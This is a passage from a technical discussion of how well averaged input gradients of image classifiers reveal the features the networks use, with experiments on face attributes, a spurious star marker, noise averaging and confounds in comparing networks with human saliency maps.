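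According to the proposal, the middle factor also hardly distorts the pattern. In four tasks on photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the correlation between $W^\top W$ and $M$ was at least 0.97.

In one experiment, two networks were trained to detect glasses, but the first layer of one was kept at its random starting weights. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the network with the trained first layer made far fewer test errors, and its first-layer matrix showed the outline of a pair of glasses. This is close to the comparison needed for the modest reading, although freezing the layer may have caused both the worse generalisation and the missing outline.

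Radhakrishnan and colleagues also retrained networks on only the 2% of pixel values that ranked highest on the diagonal of $W^\top W$. The networks became more accurate in many tasks. This is better evidence than ROAR's results on individual saliency maps, because every image kept the same pixels, so the shape of the mask could not reveal the label.

Another experiment tracked a network's accuracy and gradients together, using 500 photographs of airplanes and 53 of trucks. Each photograph had a small star in the top left corner, white for one class and black for the other. The network soon fitted nearly all the training images, with a test accuracy of roughly 80%. With further training, the average gradient shifted to the star and test accuracy rose to 99.38%. Generalisation and the gradients clearly improved together, but the gradients came to show the star and had less to do with the airplane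 or truck in the photograph.

A network that detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy relied mainly on the eyes, although people would expect it to use the lips. Its average gradient indicated this, and a test on altered pictures confirmed it. Replacing the lips in every test picture with one person's lips lowered accuracy by 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22.

Averages over a dataset succeed where single maps fail partly because feature leakage does them little harm. In the ten-input example of Shah and colleagues' theorem, the max-margin network has equal gradients at the first five coordinates for every input, although only one of them carries the label in each input. The alternative network has a gradient of 3 at that coordinate and zero elsewhere, but its average squared derivative over the dataset is $9/5 = 1.8$ at each of the first five coordinates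 and zero at the rest. The diagonals of the two networks' matrices therefore have the same pattern, which picks out the five coordinates that can carry the label.

Averaging over images also reduces the effect of noise. Suppose one pixel has a derivative of 1 in every image, all other pixels have a derivative of 0, and every derivative has independent noise with standard deviation 2 added to it. The squared derivative averages 5 at the informative pixel and 4 elsewhere. In a single map, the squared noise varies by about 5.7 from pixel to pixel, which hides the difference of 1. After averaging over 10,000 images, it varies by only about 0.06.

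Noise from leftover initial weights isn't fully independent between images, so averaging wouldn't remove all of it. In their tests on 121 tabular datasets, Radhakrishnan and colleagues reduced this problem by starting the first layer's weights near zero and subtracting the initial weights before computing $W^\top W$.

A single average over the dataset can't resemble each photograph. It is most useful when the informative features stay in the same place, as the eyes do in similarly framed portraits. If the object could be anywhere, the average would probably blur towards the middle, like the average human map that outperformed half the networks of Fel and colleagues.

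### What else differs between networks

Accurate networks usually differ from less accurate ones in several ways that directly affect gradients. The ConvNeXt and the DenseNet121 in Fel and colleagues' comparison have different architectures, and activation functions and batch normalisation alone can change how grainy a gradient is. Six of the convolutional networks were also trained on images outside ImageNet. More data can both raise accuracy and change which cues a network uses, so the lower agreement of recent networks may not result from their accuracy.

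Across networks trained with different augmentation, alignment could correlate with accuracy positively, negatively or not at all. In Novak and colleagues' experiments, augmentation improved generalisation and shortened the gradients, so it may be a common cause of both. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, stronger noise on the training images made the pictures along the gradient more recognisable while accuracy hardly changed.

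Image resolution also affects measured alignment. When Bordt and colleagues enlarged the same digits, a smaller fraction of every kind of map lay in the tangent space. Human clicks are also too imprecise for pixel-by-pixel comparison, which penalises finely detailed gradients. Fel and colleagues partly address this by shrinking the maps, but that doesn't undo the effect of training at a different resolution.

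Comparisons across networks can mislead, as research on the perception of gloss shows. One study found that a generative network matched people's judgements of how glossy a surface looks better than a classifier did, and attributed this to generative learning. When Chang Ortega and colleagues later used the same architecture for both objectives, the classifier did better than the purely generative network, and an equal mixture of the two objectives did best.
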